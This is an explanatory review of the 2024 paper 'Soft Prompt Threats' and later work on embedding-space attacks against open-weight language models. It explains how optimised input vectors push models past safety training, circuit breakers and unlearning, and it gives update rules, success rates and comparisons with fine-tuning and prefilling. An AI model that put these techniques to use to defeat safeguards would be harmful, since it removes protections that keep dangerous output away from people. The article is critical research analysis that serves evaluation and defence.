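# "Soft Prompt Threats" (Schwinn et al., 2024): embedding-space attacks on safety training and unlearning in open-weight language models

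## What is an embedding-space attack, and what did the paper set out to test?

An embedding-space attack is a way to make a language model produce output that its developers trained it to withhold. The attacker uses numerical optimisation to compute a few vectors and feeds them to the model where the vectors for ordinary words would go, without editing the model or searching for a clever wording. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) built such an attack for chat models and tested it against two kinds of protection: safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model.

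### From words to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a Meta model that features heavily in the paper, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model then looks up each token's row in a table. This row is the token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2. All later computation starts from the embeddings rather than the tokens.

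The table has 32,000 rows, but a list of 4,096 numbers can take vastly more values, so almost every possible vector matches no token and nobody can type it. The model can still process such a vector, because its arithmetic works on any numbers of the right shape. Engineers already used this for a harmless purpose in "soft prompting", where they replace a written prompt with vectors learned for a task instead of retraining the model. Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that these learned vectors sit in regions of the embedding space apart from natural language, and warned that attackers might exploit them.

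Safety training and unlearning both change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Safety training is further training that teaches an already trained model to refuse harmful requests. The model may still have the knowledge it declines to share. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. That data might be personal records that someone wants deleted (Schwinn and colleagues mention European privacy law), a copyrighted book, or dangerous technical material. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove in practice once a model has learned it.

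Both protections matter more when anyone can download the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what goes in and what comes out. Casper and colleagues note that users who hold the weights can trivially switch off any such filter. That leaves only what training has put into the weights. Schwinn and colleagues call these models "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact because most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. A weakness that researchers find after release therefore stays in every downloaded copy.

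### The threat model

Schwinn and colleagues assume an attacker with a complete copy of the model, who can read its weights and internal activations. The attacker leaves the weights frozen and changes only the input vectors, which may grow without limit. This allows the attacker more freedom than is typical in image recognition research, where the attacker may usually alter a picture only slightly. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit because they want to know the worst the model can be made to do.

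The assumption also rules out attacks on services that accept only text, because they offer no way to insert a vector. The vectors also don't transfer directly between models, because each model has its own embedding space. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) gave these two limits as the reason earlier work had mostly ignored these attacks. They argued that plenty of harm doesn't require an online service, since someone who wants instructions for malware, or misinformation in bulk, can run a downloaded model at home. The attacker is the model's own user, so the attack doesn't depend on tricking anyone else.

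The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other options for that user, including fine-tuning a model for harmful uses and undoing its earlier safety training. Another method would not be much of a finding by itself, so "Soft Prompt Threats" also compares its attack with fine-tuning and with discrete attacks, which consist of real tokens and can be typed. The comparison covers whether each attack succeeds across varied requests, how much compute it requires, and whether the resulting text is coherent. Coherence was in doubt for the embedding-space attack because vectors that correspond to no word might turn the output into noise.

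The researchers also saw the attacks as a tool for auditors. An attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if the model correctly answers a question about something it had supposedly unlearned, the knowledge was presumably still in the weights. This inference holds only if the attack vectors did not supply the answer themselves, so the researchers kept the answers, and any keywords that would give them away, out of the optimisation. In a smaller experiment, they tested whether the same technique could extract text from a model's original training data.

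### How the attack works

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, so a reply that opens with agreement tends to continue the same way. The attack exploits this by optimising for an affirmative target, a short opening that agrees to answer and stops before the forbidden content begins. The model then writes the rest on its own.

The equations need six symbols. For a request with the number i:

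- eᵢ is the list of embeddings of the request's tokens, each a vector of D numbers.
- aᵢ is the list of attack vectors, n of them, also with D numbers each. The authors use the same n for every request.
- ‖ means that one list follows the other, so eᵢ ‖ aᵢ is the request with the attack vectors appended.
- F is the model, which turns that input into probabilities for the tokens of the reply.
- yᵢ is the affirmative target.
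- L is the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the target.

For a target of m tokens, the loss in its usual averaged form is

L = −(1/m) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first target token, p₂ the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on. A token with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 only about 0.1. Pushing the loss down therefore makes the agreeing opening more likely.

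The attack does this in repeated small steps. At step t,

aᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ(t) − α · sign(∇L(F(eᵢ ‖ aᵢ(t)), yᵢ))

The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each number in the attack vectors increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and α is the step size.

This example shows one step with made-up numbers. Suppose the attack uses a single vector, (0.50, −0.20), the gradient there is (3.0, −0.04), and the step size α is 0.1. The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1), so the attack subtracts 0.1 from the first coordinate and adds 0.1 to the second, giving (0.40, −0.10). This new vector need not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. The loss should fall by about 0.1 × (3.0 + 0.04), or 0.30. If the target were a single token and the loss started at 2.0, the token's probability would rise from about 0.14 to about 0.18. These figures are approximate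 because the gradient changes along the way, which is why the attack recomputes it at every step.

Ordinary gradient descent would have moved the first coordinate by 0.3 and the second by only 0.004. The sign function moves both by the same amount, regardless of how steep the slope is. Schwinn and colleagues tried plain gradient descent, a version scaled by the gradient's length, one with momentum, and the signed version, and found the signed version the most stable. In their 2023 experiments, the attack also worked without the sign function but needed roughly ten times as many iterations.

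The authors pursue two objectives with this update. An individual attack finds separate vectors for each request:

minimise over aᵢ: L(F(eᵢ ‖ aᵢ), yᵢ)

A universal attack finds one set of vectors, a, that lowers the average loss over N requests:

minimise over a: (1/N) · Σᵢ L(F(eᵢ ‖ a), yᵢ)

An attacker can then append the same vectors to requests that were not used in the optimisation. Success on these new requests is more informative because a universal attack must exploit something that works across many requests, whereas an individual attack might succeed only because it closely fits one. For unlearned models, "Soft Prompt Threats" adds a variant that also decodes the model's intermediate layers.

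### Why vectors are easier to find than words

Twenty attack vectors in the smallest Llama 2 contain 81,920 adjustable numbers. Searching over that many is manageable because a single backward pass through the model gives the slope of the attack's loss with respect to each number, and the attack can then change them all at once by any amount.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ strings, with no intermediate values between tokens. The gradient can suggest which token swaps might help, but an attacker has to try a swap to find out whether it does. The best-known attack of this type, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, tests candidate swaps in batches. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran it with 20 tokens, 250 steps and 512 candidates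 per step, or 128,000 candidates for one request. In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues used an embedding-space attack that needed an average of 8.8 forward-and-backward passes to produce the target opening in the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The two studies are not a matched comparison, and a model that produces the opening has not yet given a harmful answer, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that searching embedding space is easier.

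Every string of tokens has its own embeddings, so text attacks are a tiny subset of the possible embedding-space attacks of the same length. The best possible embedding-space attack therefore reaches a loss at least as low as the best possible text attack. Withstanding a well-run embedding-space attack would be better evidence of a model's safety than withstanding a text attack such as GCG. However, breaking a model with an embedding-space attack does not prove that a typed prompt could do the same.

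### Counting success over many attempts

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which it obtains the unwanted output according to some judge. Schwinn and colleagues mostly report a more demanding test of the model, the cumulative attack success rate (C-ASR). They make several attempts on each request and count the request as a success if at least one attempt works. For n requests,

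C-ASR = (1/n) · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

where δᵢ is 1 if the correct answer, or a harmful one, appears in any of the responses to request i, and 0 otherwise.

The paper argues for testing a model repeatedly because a secret should not leak on any attempt, so a single test is weak evidence of how well the model protects it. The paper cites Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security must not depend on obscurity. That principle concerns attackers who know the design, not attackers who try often, but the argument holds without it because an attacker with their own copy of the model can try as often as they like, and no operator can lock them out.

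This measure does raise the reported success rate, though. If an attack had a 10% chance of success on each of 20 independent attempts, its reported rate would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more extreme example from studies of text attacks, in which a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They conclude that best-of-many rates aren't comparable to single-try rates. Nguyen and colleagues give the same formula but still recommend reporting cumulative failures, because one refusal can hide unsafe behaviour that repeated requests bring out.

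The formula is for independent attempts, which is a simplification used for illustration. The attempts in *Soft Prompt Threats* are successive points of one optimisation, and neighbouring points have similar vectors, so they will often succeed or fail together. The real inflation could be much smaller than the formula's result, though it is not negligible. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues report that the success rate of individual attacks on Llama 2 rose from 68.5% to 100% when they counted repeated attempts during the optimisation. The number of attempts is also unclear. The main text of the NeurIPS version gives 20 for all experiments, but according to the appendix, the unlearning attacks were checked at each of 100 iterations. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 18% with 20 attempts and 63% with 100.

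C-ASR also suits attacks that seek harmful answers better than attacks that try to recover deleted facts. An attacker can often recognise a harmful answer among 20 responses, but a deleted fact may appear alongside many wrong answers, and the attacker has no reference answer to tell them apart.

### Three versions of the work

Schwinn and colleagues first presented the attack in their 2023 paper at the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". Most of that paper warns about careless tests of defences, and one section covers the attack. Its printed update rule differs from the 2024 paper's in that it adds the perturbation to the request's own embeddings and has a plus sign where minimising the loss requires a minus.

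The February 2024 preprint added unlearning, universal attacks and the cumulative measure. It also moved the attack vectors to the end of the request, because altering the request's own embeddings risked overfitting and poorer text. The NeurIPS 2024 main-track version added Llama 3 and two models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful output. It also added a comparison with four discrete attacks, an attempt to turn the attack into typed prompts, and the training-data experiment. The preprint is still on arXiv with its older results, but the figures here come from the NeurIPS version unless the text names another.

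The change of benchmark matters most for interpreting the results. In the preprint, a response counted as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The NeurIPS version instead uses HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with a trained judge model. Phrase matching can greatly overstate how often attacks succeed. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into rarely used languages, 96.0% of the attacks counted as successful under phrase matching, but only 2.7% did under a language-model judge that assessed whether the response was specific and convincing.

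## How completely did the attack undo safety training?

Schwinn and colleagues obtained a harmful answer to every request from all five models in their main test, according to HarmBench's judge model. They optimised separate vectors for each of HarmBench's standard requests and measured success by C-ASR, which counts a request as a success if any of 20 outputs is harmful. The models were Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters, and versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with circuit breakers. C-ASR was also 100% on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is roughly nine times the size of the Llama 3 model in the main test.

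These results mean more for some models than others, because some had little safety training to undo. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that, with no attack, an ordinary Mistral chat model gave harmful answers to 57.8% of HarmBench requests and Llama 3 to 12.4%. The Llama models and the two models with circuit breakers are therefore harder tests of the attack.

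Schwinn and colleagues compared their attack with four discrete attacks. Three (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) run automatically. The fourth needs a person to write a template for each model, and it was the only one with a success rate close to that of the embedding-space attack. The researchers could not try it on the circuit-breaker models because its inventors had published no template for them. The embedding-space attack took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the model, while the discrete attacks took roughly 210 to 2,200 seconds.

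Those times probably don't cover a whole attack. The researchers ran 200 iterations against the ordinary models and 2,000 against the ones with circuit breakers, yet the times barely differ. They more likely cover only the time needed to produce the affirmative opening, which took nine iterations on average. At that rate, 200 iterations would take under half a minute, still far faster than any of the discrete attacks. The full 2,000 would take about five minutes, which would eliminate the advantage over the fastest discrete attacks.

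The researchers optimised the universal attack on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests for Llama 2, 97.5% for Mistral with circuit breakers and 96.25% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers. The attacks on the two models with circuit breakers ran for ten times as many iterations and began from a different starting point, so the higher rates don't mean that the defence made the models easier to attack. The researchers also found that an attacked model could help produce ordinary text attacks, some of which worked.

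### Fluency and toxicity

To check that the attacked models still wrote coherent text, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The attacked models' answers had lower perplexity than their normal answers, and the drop was largest for Mistral. This is good evidence that the answers weren't gibberish, but weaker evidence of their quality, because repetitive text can also have low perplexity. Repetition was a problem in these experiments, since attacks that started from one repeated character often produced output that repeated it too.

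The researchers also scored the answers with toxic-bert, a classifier that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The attack raised toxicity scores significantly for Llama 2 (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁴) and Mistral (p ≈ 0.007) but made no detectable difference for Vicuna (p ≈ 0.73). One possible reason is that Vicuna was already giving harmful answers without an attack. Another is that toxic-bert often misses toxicity that isn't explicit, as Schwinn and colleagues noted in the preprint, so calm, polite instructions for a crime could get a low score.

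Neither check covers whether the answers were correct. The researchers say they did not test whether forcing a model to agree makes it invent more. A "success" in these experiments only has to comply with the request, so it might be useless to someone who tried to follow it.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Schwinn and colleagues compared the universal attack with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that compresses the model and trains a small set of added weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 especially harmful conversations from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to test its own models. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 88.8% of the held-out requests. The universal attack matched that rate after 9 iterations and reached 91.6% after 20, while using less memory.

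The 2.8-percentage-point difference in success rate is small, amounting to no more than three requests, since the held-out half contained at most about 100. The researchers report only one fine-tuning set-up, and a longer run or more data might have produced a higher rate. The comparison also favours the attack if its rate is based on several attempts per request and the fine-tuned model's rate on one.

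The preprint and the NeurIPS version both report 88.8% for fine-tuning, although the preprint used different requests, a different split and phrase matching instead of a judge model. In the preprint, the universal attack caught up with fine-tuning after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90. The identical fine-tuning figures could be a coincidence. But if the researchers carried the figure over from the older test, the two methods in the NeurIPS version were tested on different requests and scored differently. It is safer to conclude that the universal attack was about as effective as a light fine-tune and needed fewer iterations.

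### How much of the 100% comes from repeated attempts?

The dispute over circuit breakers provides the clearest evidence of how completely the attack undid safety training, because it separates the effect of a better attack from the effect of more attempts. Zou and colleagues built this defence by training the model to move its internal representations of harmful text away from their original directions, so that it would become incoherent if it began a harmful answer. The training also kept representations of ordinary text close to the originals. They reported that this cut the success rate of an embedding-space attack from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3, with almost no loss of capability. They nonetheless called the attack "an unrealistically strong threat model".

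Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found those low rates suspicious because in other fields, an attack that can change continuous inputs without limit is expected to succeed every time. In July 2024 they reran the test with the original code and judge but made three changes. They replaced plain gradient descent with the signed version. They started from a meaningful instruction, because the original starting point of repeated letters made the models repeat those letters after the agreeing opening. They also judged 20 outputs per request, one after every five iterations.

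| Version of the attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test by Zou and colleagues | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed updates and new starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 outputs judged per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes added about 42 percentage points on each model. Judging 20 outputs added another 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3, so repeated attempts account for about half of the total rise. Repeated attempts also mattered on Llama 2, where the preprint's figure rose from 68.5% to 100%.

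The middle row of the table alone overturns the original estimate, because a better-run attack beat the defence more than half the time without any extra attempts. The bottom row shows that the defence did not reliably protect the model on any of the requests. The 52% to 57% range is a better guide to how often a single output is harmful, since the attacked model doesn't give a harmful answer every time.

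### Can the judge be trusted?

A request counts as broken if the judge marks even one of 20 outputs as harmful, which also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked some verdicts by hand. In a sample of 20 outputs, they found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, but other outputs for that request were harmful. They also found three harmful outputs among 20 that the judge had marked as harmless. They concluded that the judge had probably not overstated the success rate.

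Later work gives more reason for caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), co-written by Schwinn, collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that four models gave in response to plain harmful requests and several kinds of text attack. The automatic judge StrongREJECT had marked all of them as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average when tested on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

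Those numbers don't transfer directly to the embedding-space results, because the team did not test embedding-space attacks. It also labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that a judge recognises easily. Still, the problem the team describes is worst for measures such as C-ASR, because false alarms accumulate with more attempts. If only 22% of flagged outputs were harmful, a request with one flagged output would have a 22% chance of having produced a harmful one. With five flagged outputs and independent errors, the chance would be 71%. This is why the team recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

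Schwinn and Geisler's hand check suggests a much lower error rate than that, but one mistake in 20 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. The error rate could be higher for circuit breakers, because they push models towards incoherent text, which the 2026 team warns may be especially hard to judge. The true success rate against circuit breakers may well be somewhat below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be near the original 10% to 16%.

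### A weaker result on a standard benchmark

The embedding-space attack did less well in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models. The researchers used StrongREJECT to score each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This cap excludes attacks that remove refusals but also badly damage the model's abilities. Without the cap, the most harmful version of full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

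The six attacks that fine-tuned the models on harmful data had average scores from 0.76 to 0.84. The most effective of these trained models on harmful requests with an added "educational" excuse. Hossain and colleagues report that the embedding-space attack produced "comparatively mild harmfulness increases" in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Part of the gap probably comes from tuning. Hossain and colleagues tuned the other eight attacks but not the embedding-space attack, because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. They used fixed settings from Schwinn and Geisler, with 20 vectors and 100 steps, which had not been chosen for the models they tested. Schwinn and colleagues had used 200 steps on ordinary models and 2,000 on those with circuit breakers.

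The scoring also differs. A request that yields one harmful answer in 20 counts as a full success under C-ASR, but its average StrongREJECT score could be as low as 0.05. If TamperBench scored one answer per request, the fair comparison is with Schwinn and Geisler's 52% to 57%, and much of the apparent conflict disappears. The choice of judge also affects the scores, but less. When Hossain and colleagues replaced their main StrongREJECT judge with a smaller one, the average score for malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

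The attacks also optimise for different things. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,350 examples, and the harmful ones paired a request with a full answer, so the models were trained to write the kind of detail that raises a StrongREJECT score. An embedding-space attack optimises only for a response that begins by agreeing to the request. The cap on lost capability, however, can't explain why fine-tuning was more effective, because relaxing the cap made the fine-tuned models even more harmful.

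TamperBench therefore shows that the attack's published settings do not carry over well to a wider set of models and a stricter score. It does not show how well a tuned version would do, but its results suggest that fine-tuning is the better choice for an attacker today.

### Why not just fine-tune?

That result strengthens an objection to this line of work. Anyone who can insert vectors into a model already has its weights and can fine-tune the refusals away. Schwinn and colleagues reply that their attack takes less computation, needs no harmful training data, and is useful as a diagnostic tool.

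Whether an embedding attack takes less computing time than fine-tuning depends on how many requests the attacker has. Schwinn and colleagues based their efficiency claim on the universal attack, which is optimised once and then reused. The long computing time in TamperBench probably comes from optimising a separate attack for every request, whereas a fine-tuned model can answer any number of requests after one training run. Individual attacks would save time for someone with a handful of questions, but a universal attack or fine-tuning would be better for producing harmful text in bulk.

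The attack's data requirements give it only a small advantage over fine-tuning. It needs harmful requests and agreeing openings to the replies, but no harmful answers. Fine-tuning needs only a few harmful answers, and these are easy to find in public datasets. Hossain and colleagues used 64 examples to bring Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a StrongREJECT score of 0.93.

Prefilling is even simpler than fine-tuning. A person who runs a model writes the agreeing opening of its reply and lets it continue from there, which needs no optimisation. When Zou and colleagues tried this on models without circuit breakers, it succeeded on 95.0% of requests for Mistral and 84.9% for Llama 3, slightly more than their embedding-space attack. Prefilling may also have contributed to the results in "Soft Prompt Threats". According to its appendix, the researchers generated the test outputs after the request, the vectors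 and the affirmative target, so the agreeing opening may already have been in place.

The optimised vectors may add little on ordinary models, but they matter more on defended ones. Circuit breakers cut prefilling's success rate to 4.9% on Mistral and 3.3% on Llama 3, while Schwinn and Geisler's version of the embedding-space attack succeeded on more than half of the requests even before they counted extra outputs.

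This supports the third reply, which is the most convincing. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can teach a model new content, so a harmful answer afterwards doesn't show what the original model could do. An embedding-space attack avoids that problem because it doesn't change the weights. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a "sanity check" for new defences, and it showed that an earlier estimate of circuit breakers' robustness was far too optimistic.

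The 2026 paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the opposite objection, that research on tamper-resistant models has concentrated too much on fine-tuning, when people who host a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a developer has to test for both kinds of attack. In TamperBench, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

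## Did the attack recover knowledge that unlearning had left in the model?

The attack probably recovered some knowledge that unlearning had left in the model, but less than the headline figures suggest. Schwinn and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. They also tested it on Llama 2 models that had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of those facts. In a third experiment, they tried to extract the text of a book from an ordinary model.

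### The Harry Potter test

GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. For each question, it also wrote an affirmative target that stopped before the answer. The researchers checked the set by hand and counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared in any of the model's responses.

| Model and method | Correct answers out of 55 | Reported rate |
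|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, no attack | 19 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 2 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, head projection | 4 | 7.2% |
| Unlearned model, probability delta | 5 | 9.0% |
| Unlearned model, individual embedding attack | 14 | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | about 15 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, universal embedding attack | 17 | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack plus sampling | 21 | 38.2% |

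The counts follow from the published percentages, except that 27.8% fits 15 of 54 questions better than any number out of 55. Head projection and probability delta, which Vaidehi Patil and colleagues published in 2023, search a model's intermediate layers for likely answers. Repeated sampling draws 100 random answers to each question without using attack vectors. Its best result across several levels of randomness was 27.8%.

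The correct answers alone are fairly strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. Without an attack, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom as Harry's two best friends. Under attack, it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. A model that had lost everything about the books would be very unlikely to produce those names, or Aragog, the name of Hagrid's giant spider.

Three of the universal attack's 17 correct answers never appeared in the model's normal output. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers, and normally only the last layer's result is turned into text. The researchers also turned every earlier layer's result into text, in case a fact was present partway through the model but missing from its final answer. The last layer gave 14 of the correct answers, and the other three came from earlier layers, though none came from the first 16.

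Using more attack vectors made the results worse. Individual attacks found 14 answers with one vector and 11 with 20. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since large vectors coincided with less natural text and fewer correct answers. This is also weak evidence that the vectors weren't supplying the answers, because if they had been, extra vectors would have helped.

The comparison with the original model is less convincing. Schwinn and colleagues describe the attacked model's 30.9% as close to the original's 34.5%, but the original had one attempt per question and the attacked model had at least 20, possibly 100. If the researchers decoded all 32 layers at each of 100 attempts, the keyword could have appeared in any of 3,200 texts per question. With as many attempts as the attacked model, the original would probably have answered more than the 19 questions it answered with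 one attempt at each.

The preprint also gives the average success rate per attempt. Repeated sampling averaged 3.6%, the same as the unlearned model's ordinary score, so it helped only by allowing more attempts. Embedding-space attacks that produced the affirmative opening averaged 9.7%. The attack therefore made a typical answer more likely to be right, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the unlearned model and the original. Some of that gain may have come from the affirmative opening itself, and the paper reports no test of the opening without the vectors.

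The researchers also optimised universal vectors on a quarter of the questions and tested them on the other 42. In the best of 12 settings, the model answered 12 of the 42 (28.6%). Because this is the highest of 12 results, it probably overstates what an auditor should expect. When they optimised on half of the questions, the best result was 5 of the other 28. Still, the unlearned model would have answered only one or two of the 42 without an attack.

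### Invented authors and the text of a book

TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can't know about them until it trains on the benchmark. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on TOFU and then used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of the benchmark, which is 40 questions about two authors. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and gradient difference adds training that preserves the other answers.

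Schwinn et al. scored responses with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the score was 0.28 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 0.26 after unlearning with gradient difference. Embedding-space attacks raised it to between 0.49 and 0.54. With universal attack vectors, the score was between 0.46 and 0.52 on questions that weren't used to optimise the vectors.

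These scores are hard to interpret because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) quotes a TOFU reference answer that reads "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." The same sentence with "Cairo, Egypt" as the birthplace would score about 0.7. Schwinn and colleagues also don't report a score for the model before unlearning, so we can't tell how much of the lost knowledge came back.

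Both versions of "Soft Prompt Threats" describe the cumulative ROUGE-1 score as the "minimum" over all responses to a question, but it was more likely the maximum. A cumulative measure is meant to credit the best of many attempts, and a minimum would include responses from the start of the optimisation, when the attack had barely changed anything. If the score was the maximum, repeated attempts inflated it. A minimum would make the result stronger than it looks, since even the worst response would overlap substantially with the reference.

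The book experiment used Llama 3 8B, which had not gone through unlearning. The researchers took pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book and optimised one set of vectors on 527 pairs, so that the model would continue from the first sentence to the second. On 100 other pairs, the vectors raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, from 0.11 to 0.22. Schwinn and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and a score of 0.22 is far from reproducing the book. The vectors could also have raised the score by steering the model towards the book's style and its characters' names. The same test on a book the model had never seen would have measured that effect.

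### Can the vectors supply the answers?

None of these experiments included an attack on a model that had never seen the data. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran that control in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* and concluded that embedding-space attacks are too powerful to audit unlearning reliably. They reasoned that if unlearning works, an answer should be harder to force out of the unlearned model than out of one that still has it. They measured difficulty by the number of attack vectors needed. Whenever 3,000 optimisation steps failed to produce the answer, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

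The original Llama 2, which had never been trained on TOFU, needed 3.07 vectors on average. The version fine-tuned on TOFU needed 2.95, and seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40. The corresponding Llama 3 models all needed between 3.11 and 3.33. None of the differences was close to statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.509). When the researchers allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

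The researchers then tried strings of random characters, which had practically no chance of appearing in the training data. One vector made the model output 150 random characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten vectors produced more than 400. This is possible because, by a rough calculation, one vector can hold far more information than 150 random characters contain. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain about 150 × log₂ 94, or 983 bits. A single Llama 2 vector has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 65,536 bits.

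This is answer-forcing, which means optimising the vectors to make the model output a chosen text whether or not it knows the content. If an auditor gets an answer this way, it is not evidence that the model knew it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack requires the answer in advance. Schwinn and colleagues instead optimised towards an opening that left out the answer, so the optimisation gave the vectors no answer to encode, and they tested universal vectors on new questions. The attack in "Soft Prompt Threats" already forced only the beginning of a reply, but Chen and colleagues leave open whether doing so would bring out unlearned passages. Their results rule out audits that optimise towards the answer itself, but they don't explain how the name Aragog came up.

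Chen and colleagues also found simpler evidence that the Harry Potter model still contained the knowledge. When they put their questions in a chat format and reworded them by hand, the model output all the information it had supposedly unlearned. Schwinn and colleagues were therefore right that knowledge remained in this model, but optimised vectors weren't needed to find it. This also makes the model a poor test of unlearning in general, and Chen and colleagues advise against using it as a benchmark.

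Their critique weakens the TOFU result more. TOFU's answers are full sentences with predictable wording, and Schwinn and colleagues never attacked a Llama 2 model that had not been trained on those answers. Such a model might also score higher once an attack makes it reply confidently in the expected form. Without that comparison, a rise in word overlap from roughly 0.27 to 0.5 is weak evidence that the unlearned model recalled facts.

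The control has its own weakness, because the number of vectors is a coarse measure. It could change only by doubling, and its standard deviation was about as large as its average. A finer measure, such as the number of optimisation steps, might have shown a difference between the models. Chen and colleagues also looked for differences in the vectors themselves by training a classifier to tell whether a vector came from the original model or the fine-tuned one, but the classifier did not generalise to the unlearned models.

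### Attacks that must work on new questions

A universal attack makes answer-forcing much less likely, because vectors optimised on some questions have no direct way to encode the answers to others. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made all their attacks universal for this reason. They tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, in which eight methods had tried to unlearn dangerous biology. They used five text attacks and six tampering attacks, which change a model's weights, its internal activations or its input vectors. The score was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%. The results for the best version from each method were:

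| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

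Text attacks recovered little knowledge, so a test limited to them would have made most of these methods look successful. For seven of the eight methods, tampering restored most or nearly all of the original model's accuracy. TAR resisted tampering better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model's writing was often not fluent.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the embedding-space attack. Che and colleagues found fine-tuning especially effective, so the last column probably reflects mainly fine-tuning. Their embedding-space attack also differed from the one in "Soft Prompt Threats". It altered the embeddings of a fixed introductory sentence, limited the size of the change, and used 64 separate biology questions for the optimisation.

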